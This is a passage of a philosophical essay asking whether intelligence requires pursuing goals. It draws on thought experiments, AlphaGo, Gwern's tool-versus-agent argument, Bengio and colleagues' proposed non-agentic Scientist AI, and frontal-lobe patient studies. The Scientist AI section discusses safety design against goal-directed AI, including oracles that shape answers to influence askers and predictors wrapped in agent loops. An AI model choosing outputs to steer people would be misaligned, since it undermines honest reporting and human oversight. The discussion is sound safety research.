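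Neither part is persuasive. A translator who works only on texts that clients send her uses her own intelligence, not theirs. And a new situation can come with a goal already set. Someone told to find a doctor in a strange city has plenty to work out, but she already knows what she is trying to do.

She does need subgoals, such as finding a pharmacy and asking there. A writer replying on the same blog says that language models trained to reason at length already appear to set subgoals in writing, keep track of them and backtrack when an approach fails. The writer admits that the written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation. The writer also suggests that models probably lack self-set goals because companies want predictable products, and mentions research on systems that do generate their own goals. The lack of such goals may therefore reflect what companies want to sell more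 than the limits of language models.

### Thinkers with no behaviour at all

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined beings that do even less than an oracle. In his book *Mental Reality* (1994), the Weather Watchers live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they are incapable of behaviour and don't even have a disposition to behave. Strawson used them to argue against the view that a link to behaviour is part of what it is to have a mind.

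Suppose a Weather Watcher has noticed that rain tends to follow when the wind turns south before noon. One morning the wind turns south, and the Watcher expects rain. Then it remembers that the rule failed last spring whenever the hills were clear, sees that they are clear now, and changes its mind. This seems to be reasoning, and some Weather Watchers could be much better at it than others. If so, intelligence requires neither outward action nor the ability to answer questions. This contradicts the claim that nothing is intelligent unless it acts, but it is compatible with the answering criterion, which says only that good answers are enough.

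The Weather Watchers are a clearer example of this point than a fully paralysed person, because they have no capacity to pursue goals. A paralysed person still has intentions that she would carry out if her nerves worked, so a defender of the goal criterion can say that she has this capacity but her paralysis blocks it.

Some philosophers would deny that the Weather Watchers story makes sense. On their view, a desire for sunshine is partly a tendency to seek it, and a belief that it will rain is partly a tendency to take an umbrella, so a creature with no tendency to do anything could have neither. But people often want things they can do nothing about, such as a fine day for a wedding, and they are pleased or disappointed when the day comes. A defender of the tendency view will say that they would arrange the weather if they could. The example doesn't settle whether wanting something requires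 a tendency to act on it if one could, and it will persuade only those who already find the Weather Watchers coherent.

Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers also doesn't explain how such minds could arise. Brains presumably evolved in large part because they helped animals to act, and children learn about objects by handling them as well as by looking. No mind may be able to learn to reason well without a history of action. Strawson takes the Weather Watchers' minds as given, so his story is no evidence against that possibility. His argument is about what the concept of a mind includes, and it is one of the strongest conceptual arguments against the claim that intelligence requires pursuing goals.

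### A library that holds every answer

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, describe an oracle that seems much less intelligent. An infinite library contains every possible book, including nonsense. A machine called the Oracle of the Library instantly retrieves the book with the correct answer to any question. They say we hesitate to call it intelligent because it generates nothing. It forms no concepts, and its answers are correct only because of how somebody happened to arrange things.

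This is close to Block's reason for rejecting his look-up machine, and the fact that the oracle never acts plays no part in it.

The case also conceals a good deal of work in the word "retrieve". Wang and Ji compare their library to the one in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel". Each of Borges's books has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters in a line, which makes 1,312,000 characters. With an alphabet of 25 symbols, there are

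25¹'³¹²'⁰⁰⁰

possible books. To single out one book among 25ⁿ, a catalogue written in the same alphabet generally needs an address n symbols long. So the address of the right book is about as long as the book itself, and finding it is no easier than writing it.

The oracle therefore needs a source for its addresses. If somebody supplied them in advance, the oracle is Block's machine again. If it works out for itself which book is right, it generates its answers, and Wang and Ji's reason for calling it unintelligent no longer applies.

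They also require a system to reconcile conflicting ideas by giving reasons, and to keep an identity over time, which includes being able to explain why it has changed its mind. An oracle that forgot every exchange would not meet the second requirement. But one that kept a record of its answers and could say why it had revised them might meet both while only answering questions.

### Whether working out an answer is already goal pursuit

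In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole answered an old question in one line:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime in 1644. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it was not prime, but he did not find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole later found them, which he said had taken him "three years of Sundays", according to the mathematician E. T. Bell. The result was a single answer to a single question, but to reach it Cole had to pursue one aim for years, choosing what to try, checking his results and giving up on lines that led nowhere.

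A supporter of the goal criterion can therefore say that an oracle was never a counterexample, because if it answers hard questions by working them out, it pursues a goal every time. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) fits this reply. The features of intelligence it lists include trial and revision, as in a mathematician's abandoned approaches, and work that extends over time, such as a scientist's years on one problem. Another is feedback from the medium, and its examples include a painter responding to the canvas and a mathematician responding to a proof. On this account, the feedback can come from a problem on paper.

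Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also allows for agents that only answer questions. He uses "agentic planning" to mean using a model of the world to form plans that serve some objective, and then carrying them out. A system can do this without any particular opportunities for action, so one that can only answer questions can count. Its plans may concern how to distribute its own cognitive resources, and it may have objectives only while it is working on a task. But Carlsmith excludes a system that merely writes an excellent business plan on request. To qualify, it would have to produce the plan in order to choose outputs that promote its own objectives.

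One of his examples of a planner is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, lets us measure how much working things out improves an answer. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tested it with and without search. Without search, its neural network chose a move immediately from the board position. With search, the program explored possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Taken literally, that gap means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

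In a sense, "What is the best move here?" is just a question. The version with search answered it by pursuing an objective, and answered it far better as a result. But the version without search was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, and it chose moves by recognising good ones, with no inquiry at the moment of answering. It had learned to do this from millions of games played with search, so its training still involved inquiry.

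Human thinking may also involve less action than Cole's Sundays suggest. In *Mental Ballistics* (2003), Strawson argued that we can set our minds to a problem and bring them back when they wander, but the thoughts then either come or don't. If he is right, Cole acted more in returning to the problem each week than in having the ideas that solved it.

Answering is therefore a kind of goal pursuit for hard questions and for thinkers who can't see the answer at once. That covers most of the answers that impress us, but not every intelligent answer. It also does little to defend the goal criterion against Chen and colleagues. If inquiry counts as pursuing a goal, an oracle that inquires meets the criterion, and their conclusion that it is intelligent still holds. They would only have been wrong to treat it as having no goals.

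Some of the contrast between answering and pursuing would remain. Cole's number didn't change during the three years he worked on it, whereas a shop's customers leave while the manager is thinking. A shop also has to keep making a profit every month, while an inquiry ends when it finds the answer.

Some questions also can't be settled by thought alone. A shopkeeper can push a shelf to find out whether it's loose. To learn whether a lower price would sell more candles, she may have to lower the price for a week and count the sales. An oracle that never acts could tell her what to try, but it would have to wait for her to report what happened. Unless it already had all the relevant facts, it would need people to act on its behalf before it could answer every question.

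Choosing how to work is different from choosing what to say. Cole picked his next calculation because of where it might lead, but he gave those two factors because they were correct, whatever the audience might do with them. An oracle could likewise be an agent when working out an answer but not when choosing what to reply. Scientist AI, a proposed design meant to predict without pursuing goals, depends on something like this separation. An oracle that chose its replies for their effects on the people who asked would be pursuing goals in the world through those people, even if it only talked.

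## Scientist AI, a design meant to predict without pursuing goals

Some researchers are trying to build something close to the imaginary oracle in the last section. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it has observed and answer questions, but would have no goals in the world. Lead author Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks.

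The group proposed this design for safety, because they think very capable agents might pursue goals that conflict with ours. The proposal also tests the claim that nobody could build a system that answers questions well unless it also pursues goals.

### Three properties of an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties that come in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions available to a system, which determine how much it can change things. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.

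A system can have some of these without the others. Someone with locked-in syndrome who can't move her eyes may be very intelligent and want many things, but she has no affordances. A chess program has the goal of winning but no knowledge beyond chess. A language model trained only to predict text has a great deal of knowledge and, on this account, no goals. It usually gets goals from the further training that turns it into an assistant.

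This definition assumes that a system can be intelligent without pursuing goals, so it can't serve as an argument against the goal criterion. The authors chose their terms to work out which property they could remove to make AI safer. They think the dangers they describe require all three properties, so they kept the intelligence, removed the goal-directedness and limited the affordances to stating probabilities.

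Bengio and colleagues count a prediction as a use of knowledge. This seems right, since a doctor who correctly predicts how an illness will develop has used her knowledge even if nobody can treat it. Someone could accept the definition and still argue that using knowledge means acting on it, so a system that only answers never uses what it knows. It is harder to say whether a system can acquire enough knowledge without acting.

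### How the system would answer a question

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each one a weight based on how well it explains the data and how short it is:

weight of a theory ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | theory)

L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival but explains the data equally well gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X, which includes any background information, and a candidate answer Y. It returns the probability that Y is true given X, averaged over all the theories.

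The authors illustrate the difficulty of such questions with rain and wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because other things could have wet it. With some invented numbers, a query might go like this:

1. X is "The lawn is wet this morning" and Y is "It rained last night."
2. The world model has two theories that the data support equally well. According to both, it rains on one night in five and rain always wets the lawn. In the first theory, a sprinkler also runs on one night in four, whatever the weather. In the second, the sprinkler is broken.
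3. Take 1,000 imaginary nights, 500 under each theory. Under the first, rain wets the lawn on 100 nights and the sprinkler alone wets it on another 100. Under the second, rain wets it on 100 nights and nothing else ever does.
4. The lawn is wet on 300 nights, and it rained on 200 of them. The inference machine returns a probability of two thirds.

If the system had settled on the first theory, it would have given rain a probability of one half, and if it had settled on the second, a probability of one. Scientist AI is meant to keep both theories because ordinary training often leads a network to commit to one explanation when others fit the data just as well.

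Real questions have far too many possible causes to count like this. The inference machine would therefore be a neural network that learns to approximate the result, partly from artificial examples generated by the world model. Describing how something works can be much easier than working out what follows from the description. The paper compares this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network.

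The network would keep nothing between queries, so it would give the same answer if somebody asked the same question twice. It could take an earlier exchange into account only if the user included that exchange in the new question. A system like this can't pursue an aim for a week, because it would have no memory of the aim.

A Scientist AI might still do a good deal of reasoning to answer a question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a component called the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements that might help to settle a question, such as the steps in a proof of a mathematical conjecture. The predictor, which gives probabilities, then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. This partly resembles the inquiry that Cole carried out on his Sundays, though it all happens within one query. Even if it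 counts as pursuing a goal, it involves no preference about how the world should turn out, and the design is meant to remove such preferences.

### Separating claims from facts

A system that learns from human writing could learn to repeat what people say instead of working out what is true. It could also pick up people's aims, because people often write to persuade, impress or mislead. To address this, the 2026 paper proposes marking every item in the training data as either a fact or a claim that someone made. Facts include direct measurements, computation results and proven statements. Most other writing counts as claims.

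Suppose the gardener writes that the sprinkler is broken. The data would record only that he wrote this on a certain date, and the predictor would have to explain why. The sprinkler may be broken, or he may not want anyone to ask him to water the lawn. The Explainer must always include the claim being true as one possible explanation, so that the system learns to estimate whether the sprinkler is broken as well as what gardeners tend to write.

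One example in the paper is a statement by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The system could learn that the society said this while giving the theory almost no chance of being true, because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

The system would also have to represent the aims of the people who made these claims, just as a historian can explain why a general lied without lying herself. Understanding goals is a different ability from having them, and Bengio and colleagues need a predictor that understands people's goals without pursuing goals of its own.

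### Training without regard to consequences

The second addition in the 2026 design is a rule that no part of training may reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of data. By contrast, developers commonly train language models partly on the effects of their answers, by rewarding answers that human raters like.

The predictor can still answer questions about consequences. For example, it could say that customers would rush to withdraw their money if a newspaper published the predictor's forecast that their bank would fail. But nobody would have trained it to favor or prevent a bank run. Its answers should depend on the evidence, so a change in their effects should not change the answers unless the question is about those effects. This is why the authors call the predictor "disinterested".

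Some forecasts make themselves true, so accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to give. If a high estimate of a bank's chance of failing would cause a run, and a low one would keep customers calm, either could turn out accurate. A predictor that chose between them based on their consequences would be an agent, so Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to a separate program that surrounds the predictor and follows rules people can inspect. The system as a whole still needs a goal, even though the predictor doesn't have one.

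The authors also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. By "dangerous" they mean one whose answers, even after a safety check, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a threshold. The limit is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

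Those numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure R or C. It argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in the training steers towards such errors. Most of the doubt about the result therefore concerns these two arguments, not the proof. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

The argument as a whole depends on several assumptions. In plain words, the main ones are:

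- The system's language can express a correct theory of the world, and the system gives that theory some chance from the start.
- The data reveal more and more about how things work, and nobody has selected them to steer the system.
- The causes at work in the past will work in the same way in the future.
- Facts about the world explain what people say better than a theory that refers only to what people say.
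- A factual statement means to the system what it means to us, even on subjects where almost all the data are claims.
- With enough computing power, training brings the system close to the right probabilities.
- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error, and training doesn't happen to favour them.

The fifth assumption seems especially uncertain to me for machines that learn from text. On subjects with few measurements, such as a politician's motives, "this is true" could come to mean something like "sensible people say this". The authors reply that a false reading would fit badly with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence, and they recommend testing the assumption on any system that somebody builds.

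The authors acknowledge two limits. They list requirements for marking facts and claims, but don't give a complete algorithm for doing it. Deciding which statements in a large body of writing are measurements and which only report them may already take a lot of understanding. They also say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agent. Someone could put it in an agent loop and ask it at each step what an agent with a certain goal would do next.

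None of this shows that the predictor would be intelligent, since it could satisfy the bound on danger while giving useless answers. The authors argue separately for its accuracy. They say the design should keep all of a language model's power to predict, because the marked data contain everything the original text did, but they haven't tested this in practice.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

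The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that takes no actions will learn less and reason less well than one that can act. He calls a system a tool AI if it only provides information for people to act on. An agent AI can act for itself, including by choosing its data, experiments and computations.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose we want to find the melting point of a new candle wax to within a tenth of a degree, and we know only that it is between 0 and 100 degrees. If we test random temperatures, we will need about a thousand tests. If we use earlier results to choose each temperature, we can start at 50 and halve the remaining range every time, which takes ten tests. Gwern gives the general result for a simple problem of this kind: the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to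 1/ε if the learner doesn't choose them, but only to log(1/ε) if it does.

Some things are hard to learn from data that nobody chose. Gwern imagines a large set of recordings of a robot arm moving at random. Gripping an object takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the recordings would probably contain no successful grip, and a system trained on them would have nothing to imitate. An agent could try a movement, see how close it came and try a better one, which Gwern argues a tool AI cannot do.

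A system can also choose how to compute. It can focus on the important part of a picture, spend longer on a hard question or look something up in its memory. Gwern counts these as actions and reports that each has improved neural networks, citing mostly work from before 2020.

Gwern adds a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, and then it does as well as the tool. When some other action would help, it can take that action and do better. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. He also acknowledges that the proof allows the two to be equally intelligent, so his case that agents are more intelligent depends mostly on his examples.

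### Whether agency is necessary or only useful

Gwern's argument shows that agency can help, in some cases enormously, but not that intelligence requires it.

He concludes that tool AIs will be "less intelligent" than agent AIs, which implies that they can have some intelligence. Much of his evidence consists of better predictions and classifications, made with less data or computation. These are improvements in answering questions, so someone who thinks answering is enough for intelligence can accept them.

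Some items on his list also don't require agency in the sense that matters here. A network that attends to one part of a picture isn't trying to change anything outside itself. Scientist AI could do this, and could spend longer on hard questions. If such choices were enough to make a system an agent, almost all useful systems would be agents, and the distinction between tools and agents would mostly disappear.

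Gwern and Bengio and colleagues draw different conclusions from the same history of AlphaGo. The system first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional strength to well beyond any human player by playing against itself. Gwern sees this as showing what a system gains by acting, because AlphaGo could explore positions that nobody had recorded. Bengio and colleagues use it to support their design, because the extra games were generated inside a computer from known rules, as the design's artificial examples would be.

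I think each side is partly right. AlphaGo didn't need to affect the world outside the game, but it learned by trying to win, which is more than passively reading records. Doing the same elsewhere may be much harder, because AlphaGo started with the exact rules of Go, and nobody can write down the rules by which customers choose candles. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a model has generally worked less well when the system has to learn the model first.

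Under the proposal, Scientist AI would suggest the real-world experiments that should reduce its uncertainty most, people would carry them out, and the results would go into the next set of data. In the lawn example, somebody could turn on the sprinkler to see whether it works. That would settle which theory is right, which is worth one bit of information when both are equally likely. Waiting for a dry night and checking whether the lawn is wet in the morning would probably reveal little, because even a working sprinkler runs on only one night in four. That test is worth about 0.14 bits on average. The system could calculate both figures without running either experiment.

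Taken together, the predictor, the people in the laboratory, and the part that picks experiments do look like an agent, because they act in order to find things out and change their plans when the results come in. Gwern is right that somebody has to act to get this knowledge. But the predictor can benefit from others' pursuit of a goal without pursuing it itself, just as a student can learn the melting point of a wax from someone else's measurements.

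This arrangement would probably be slow. Gwern points out that if people account for half the time in a process, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. A robot learning to grip might need thousands of attempts, each depending on the last, and few people would want to carry them out by hand. An agent might therefore learn things that would take a predictor too long to learn.

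*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason for people to prefer agents. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the tool should consider every resource they have, including itself. The best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent. This gives someone who wants the goal achieved a reason to build an agent, but the tool would have needed intelligence to find the plan before it became one.

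No one has built a full-scale Scientist AI, so we don't yet know how much a system loses by not acting. In 2025, the methods for generating theories had worked only on specialised problems, with networks much smaller than those behind the leading AI models. The core components were still in development this July, when LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation where Bengio now works on the design, announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate them "at scale".

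If a finished Scientist AI answered hard questions as well as the best agents do, that would refute the claim that a system must pursue goals to give good answers. If it did worse, the cause might be its lack of agency, errors in marking the data, or poor approximations of the probabilities. To tell these causes apart, somebody would need to build two identical systems and let only one run its own experiments.

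## Patients who pass intelligence tests and cannot organise a day

Nobody has yet built two identical machines and let only one of them act, but brain damage sometimes provides a rough version of that comparison in people. Some patients answer questions about as well as they did before their injury but can no longer manage their own affairs. They have lost part of their intelligence if intelligence requires pursuing goals, but may have lost none of it if answering questions is enough.

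### Patient EVR

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes a man known as EVR, who was happily married with two children and was a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath the front of his brain. This left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

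Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the case of EVR in 1985, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, summarise what happened after his operation. He lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. But his scores were normal or superior on virtually all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (planning and controlling one's own behaviour).

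He also struggled with small decisions. Eslinger and Damasio reported that he could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant. He compared the seating plans, menus and atmosphere, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose. These were all sensible things to consider, but he had no way of ending the comparison.

He could also say how other people should handle their problems. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio described imaginary social situations to EVR and asked what someone might do in them and what would follow. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio later wrote about a patient he called Elliot, who is generally thought to be EVR. After listing many workable options in one session, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

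EVR is an unusually clear case. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls him probably the best-documented patient of this kind, and researchers may have studied him so closely because his scores were so good. His good answers don't represent everyone with this injury, since other patients with similar damage often give worse ones. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which such patients thought of fewer valid ways than comparison groups did to deal with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 such patients were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting people's nonverbal expressions of emotion.

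### Six Elements and Multiple Errands

In an ordinary intelligence test, the examiner asks one question at a time and waits for the reply, so the person never has to decide what to work on or when to stop. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess designed two tests that leave these decisions to the patient, and reported the results in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991).

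The three patients had head injuries that affected the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests of frontal lobe function.

The Six Elements test takes place at a desk:

1. The examiner hands over materials for six small jobs. Two involve dictating, two are sets of sums, and two ask for the written names of pictures.
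2. The person has 15 minutes and has to do some of every job. The examiner explains that there isn't enough time to finish them all.
3. The person may not do two jobs of the same kind one after the other.
4. Once the time starts, nobody says when to change jobs.

An even split would give each job two and a half minutes. Someone who spends all fifteen minutes on sums could get every sum right and still do very badly.

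The Multiple Errands test took place in a shopping street near a London hospital. The patients had to buy items such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and find out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while following rules such as spending as little as possible. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* explains that in this kind of test an examiner watches and notes each broken rule and omission. The method predicts everyday difficulties better than conventional tests do, but it is slow, needs the consent of local businesses and is hard to repeat in the same way elsewhere.

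All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests. They typically spent too long on one task, and on the errands they were less efficient than healthy people and broke more rules. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, mention that the rules were on a card in front of the patients, so they hadn't lost the instructions. They also understood what they were supposed to do. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* notes that frontal patients could state their aim of switching between tasks but still switched less often than controls.

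Shallice and Burgess ruled out ordinary memory loss and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them reminded them of it. Walking past a bakery can help remind a person to buy bread, but a page of sums contains no reminder to stop doing sums.

Later work fits this explanation quite well. Shallice and Cipolotti describe an experiment in which 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing something else, with a stopwatch to help them. The eight patients with damage to area 10, at the very front of the brain, pressed the key every 48 seconds on average, while the others pressed it every 32 seconds. The eight performed normally on control tasks that did not involve time.

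The trouble also seems to lie more in following a plan than in making one. An abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports that patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on a modified Six Elements test because they broke its rules, not because they planned poorly. In *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, Burgess and colleagues (2000) tried to separate such stages in a larger study. They asked 60 patients with brain damage and 60 healthy people of similar age and IQ to interleave three tasks over ten minutes. Among patients who could remember the instructions, poor performance was associated with damage to the front and inner parts of the frontal lobes.

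### Goal neglect

The psychologist John Duncan found a similar failure, which he called goal neglect, that takes only seconds and also occurs in people without brain damage. In his task, pairs of characters, some letters and some digits, appear one after another in the middle of a screen. The person has to read out only the letters on one side and watch for a symbol that shows which side to read from next.

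Suppose somebody starts on the right and sees "3 M", "T 8" and "5 R". The correct response is "M", then silence, then "R". Then a symbol appears that means "left", followed by "K 2" and "7 B". The person should now say "K" and ignore the B. Someone with goal neglect carries on as if the symbol had not appeared and says "B".

*Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes people who can state a rule but make no attempt to keep to it. This isn't forgetting in the usual sense. According to *Binet's Error*, stringent tests ensure that participants understand and remember the instructions.

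In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) say that whether people neglect an instruction depends on the complexity of all their instructions together, not on how much they have to do at any moment. An instruction that isn't currently needed can therefore cause them to neglect another. According to *Inattention and task switching performance*, Duncan's explanation is that people turn their instructions into a model of the task, whose parts compete for limited capacity. A part that loses no longer affects what the person does, although the person can still recite it.

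Goal neglect and failure on the Six Elements test may have different causes. In the letter task, the symbol for changing sides is on the screen, and people ignore it. The Six Elements test has no such symbol. A person could have trouble when a cue is missing but not when it is visible, or the other way round. In both tests, people can correctly say what they are supposed to do and still not do it. Luna, the AI shop manager that had written an attendance policy and failed to apply it, behaved similarly, though probably for a quite different reason.

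### Ryle on knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for intelligence mainly in the truths that people can state. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person can know every maxim of good chess and still play badly, or play well without being able to say what the maxims are.

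Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks about what to do and then applies the conclusion. He replied that thinking about what to do is itself an act, which people can do well or stupidly. Somebody planning a dinner might think hard about the napkins and never about the food. If every intelligent act needed earlier thinking, intelligent thinking would need earlier thinking too, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. At least some acts must therefore be intelligent because of how people do them, not because of a theory they consulted first.

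The Six Elements test contains a small version of this regress. A patient knows the rule that she must do some of every job, but doesn't apply it in time. The examiner could add a second rule, to look at the card every two minutes. The patient would then have to apply that rule at the right time, and a third rule about remembering the second would have the same problem. However many rules are on the card, at some point she has to act at the right time without another rule to prompt her.

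In 2002, Tom Manly and colleagues gave brain-injured patients the Hotel Task, a test much like Six Elements. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder* lists its five jobs, which include compiling bills, sorting coins and proofreading. People have 15 minutes to try them all. When Manly's group played brief tones during the test, the patients did about as well as healthy people. The tones carried no information about the jobs, so the patients must still have had the plan and been able to carry it out once interrupted.

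The tones worked much like the timer attached to the oracle, but someone else had to work out that interruptions would help, which a healthy person does for herself.

Ryle's argument counts against the view that intelligence is a stock of true statements. It gives much less support to the goal criterion, because answering a new question well also takes know-how. Ryle himself treated arguing and calculating as skilled activities. When EVR worked out a test problem, he showed that he knew how to reason. The patients therefore kept some practical abilities and lost others, and Ryle's distinction doesn't settle which matter more for intelligence.

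The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged his regress in 2001, arguing that people can use their knowledge of a fact without stopping to consider it. Someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob and push shows this by walking through, without first saying it to herself. If they are right, the patients may lack a piece of ordinary factual knowledge. They may know that they must switch tasks at some point, but not realise that the point has come. But it would be hard to test for this knowledge with questions, because asking "Is it time to change?" would remind them.

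### Whether the tests missed part of their intelligence

The tests may have missed a real loss of intelligence in these patients. Psychologists divide general intelligence into crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and other learned knowledge, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Common IQ tests measure both. Duncan argued that frontal damage mainly reduces fluid intelligence, so a patient with a lifetime of learning could still get a high overall score. In 1995, Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie reported on three patients with frontal damage who scored high on Wechsler's test and much lower on a test of fluid intelligence.

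Researchers can check how much this explains. They give patients and healthy people a fluid intelligence test as well as some other test, and fit an equation such as

score = a + b × fluid intelligence + d × patient

where "patient" is 1 for someone with frontal damage and 0 for anyone else. Suppose the patients score four points lower on fluid intelligence, and each such point normally goes with half a point on the other test. Fluid intelligence would then explain a gap of two points. If the patients are in fact five points behind, three remain unexplained, and d is −3.

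María Roca, Duncan and colleagues did this in 2010 with 44 patients with frontal damage. Fluid intelligence fully explained the patients' poor scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014) note that earlier work on frontal damage had found the same for verbal fluency, which asks for as many words as possible of a certain kind, and for a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order.

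The patients in the 2010 study did worse on five tests than their fluid intelligence could explain. These included the Hotel Task, interpreting proverbs, recognising social blunders and a short form of the Hayling test, in which people complete a sentence such as "The ship sank very close to the…" with an unrelated word such as "banana". Six patients did especially badly on these tests, and five of the six had damage on the right side of the brain.

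Later results don't entirely agree. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* compared frontal patients with healthy people, using a total sample of about 80. The patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower on fluid intelligence, but 1.30 lower on verbal fluency and 0.69 lower on the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. The gaps on verbal fluency and the Stroop test remained significant after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence.

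Corrections like these can go wrong if the fluid intelligence test is imprecise, because the equation then gives it too little weight. This probably doesn't explain the fluency result, since even if the two abilities were perfectly linked, a gap of 0.46 in fluid intelligence would predict a fluency gap of about 0.46, not 1.30. The mix of patients may be a better explanation for the disagreement. In this study, patients with damage on the left produced far fewer words than those with damage on the right, so a group with more left-sided injuries would have a larger fluency problem.

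Frontal damage also may not reliably lower fluid intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues, who found no link between frontal damage and worse scores on a test of reasoning about visual patterns. Shallice and Cipolotti describe a different study, of 80 patients, in which those with more damage to a network of frontal and parietal regions tended to have lower fluid intelligence. Among the 44 patients with only frontal damage, this relation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for damage outside the network.

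Even if Duncan is right, his explanation gives the goal criterion only limited support. A fluid intelligence test is a set of questions, such as which of several shapes completes a pattern. If a lower score on these questions explains why a patient can't manage a task, a defender of the answering criterion can say that the patient does give worse answers, and that the examiner should have asked harder or less familiar questions.

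Only the unexplained failures could show a kind of intelligence that questions miss, and several of those are on tasks that also involve answering questions, such as explaining a proverb or giving an unrelated word. Healthy people soon learn a strategy for the word task, though, which is to look round the room and choose an object before they hear the sentence. In a study of 91 patients, those with frontal damage rarely found such a strategy and made more than twice as many errors as healthy people. The Hotel Task is a better example for the goal criterion, because each of its jobs is easy and the hard part is getting round to all of them.

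Shallice and Cipolotti also mention an architect who had an IQ of 125 after surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. He kept the basic skills of his profession but couldn't work effectively as an architect. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman, who studied him, thought he could still add detail to an idea but could no longer move from one idea to a different kind. Most people would call this a loss of intelligence too, but one could see it in his drawings. His answer to a question such as "How else could this building be arranged?" might also have revealed it, without anyone asking him to run a project.

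### Whether they lost something other than intelligence

The competing reading is that the patients kept their intelligence but lost an ability that puts it to use, often called cognitive control. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes a proposal that people differ in how well they keep a goal active and use it to direct what they do. When the goal fades, more automatic responses take over. This is a fairly good description of the patient who carries on with her sums. She can reason about both the sums and the rules, but knowing the rules doesn't make her stop doing the sums.

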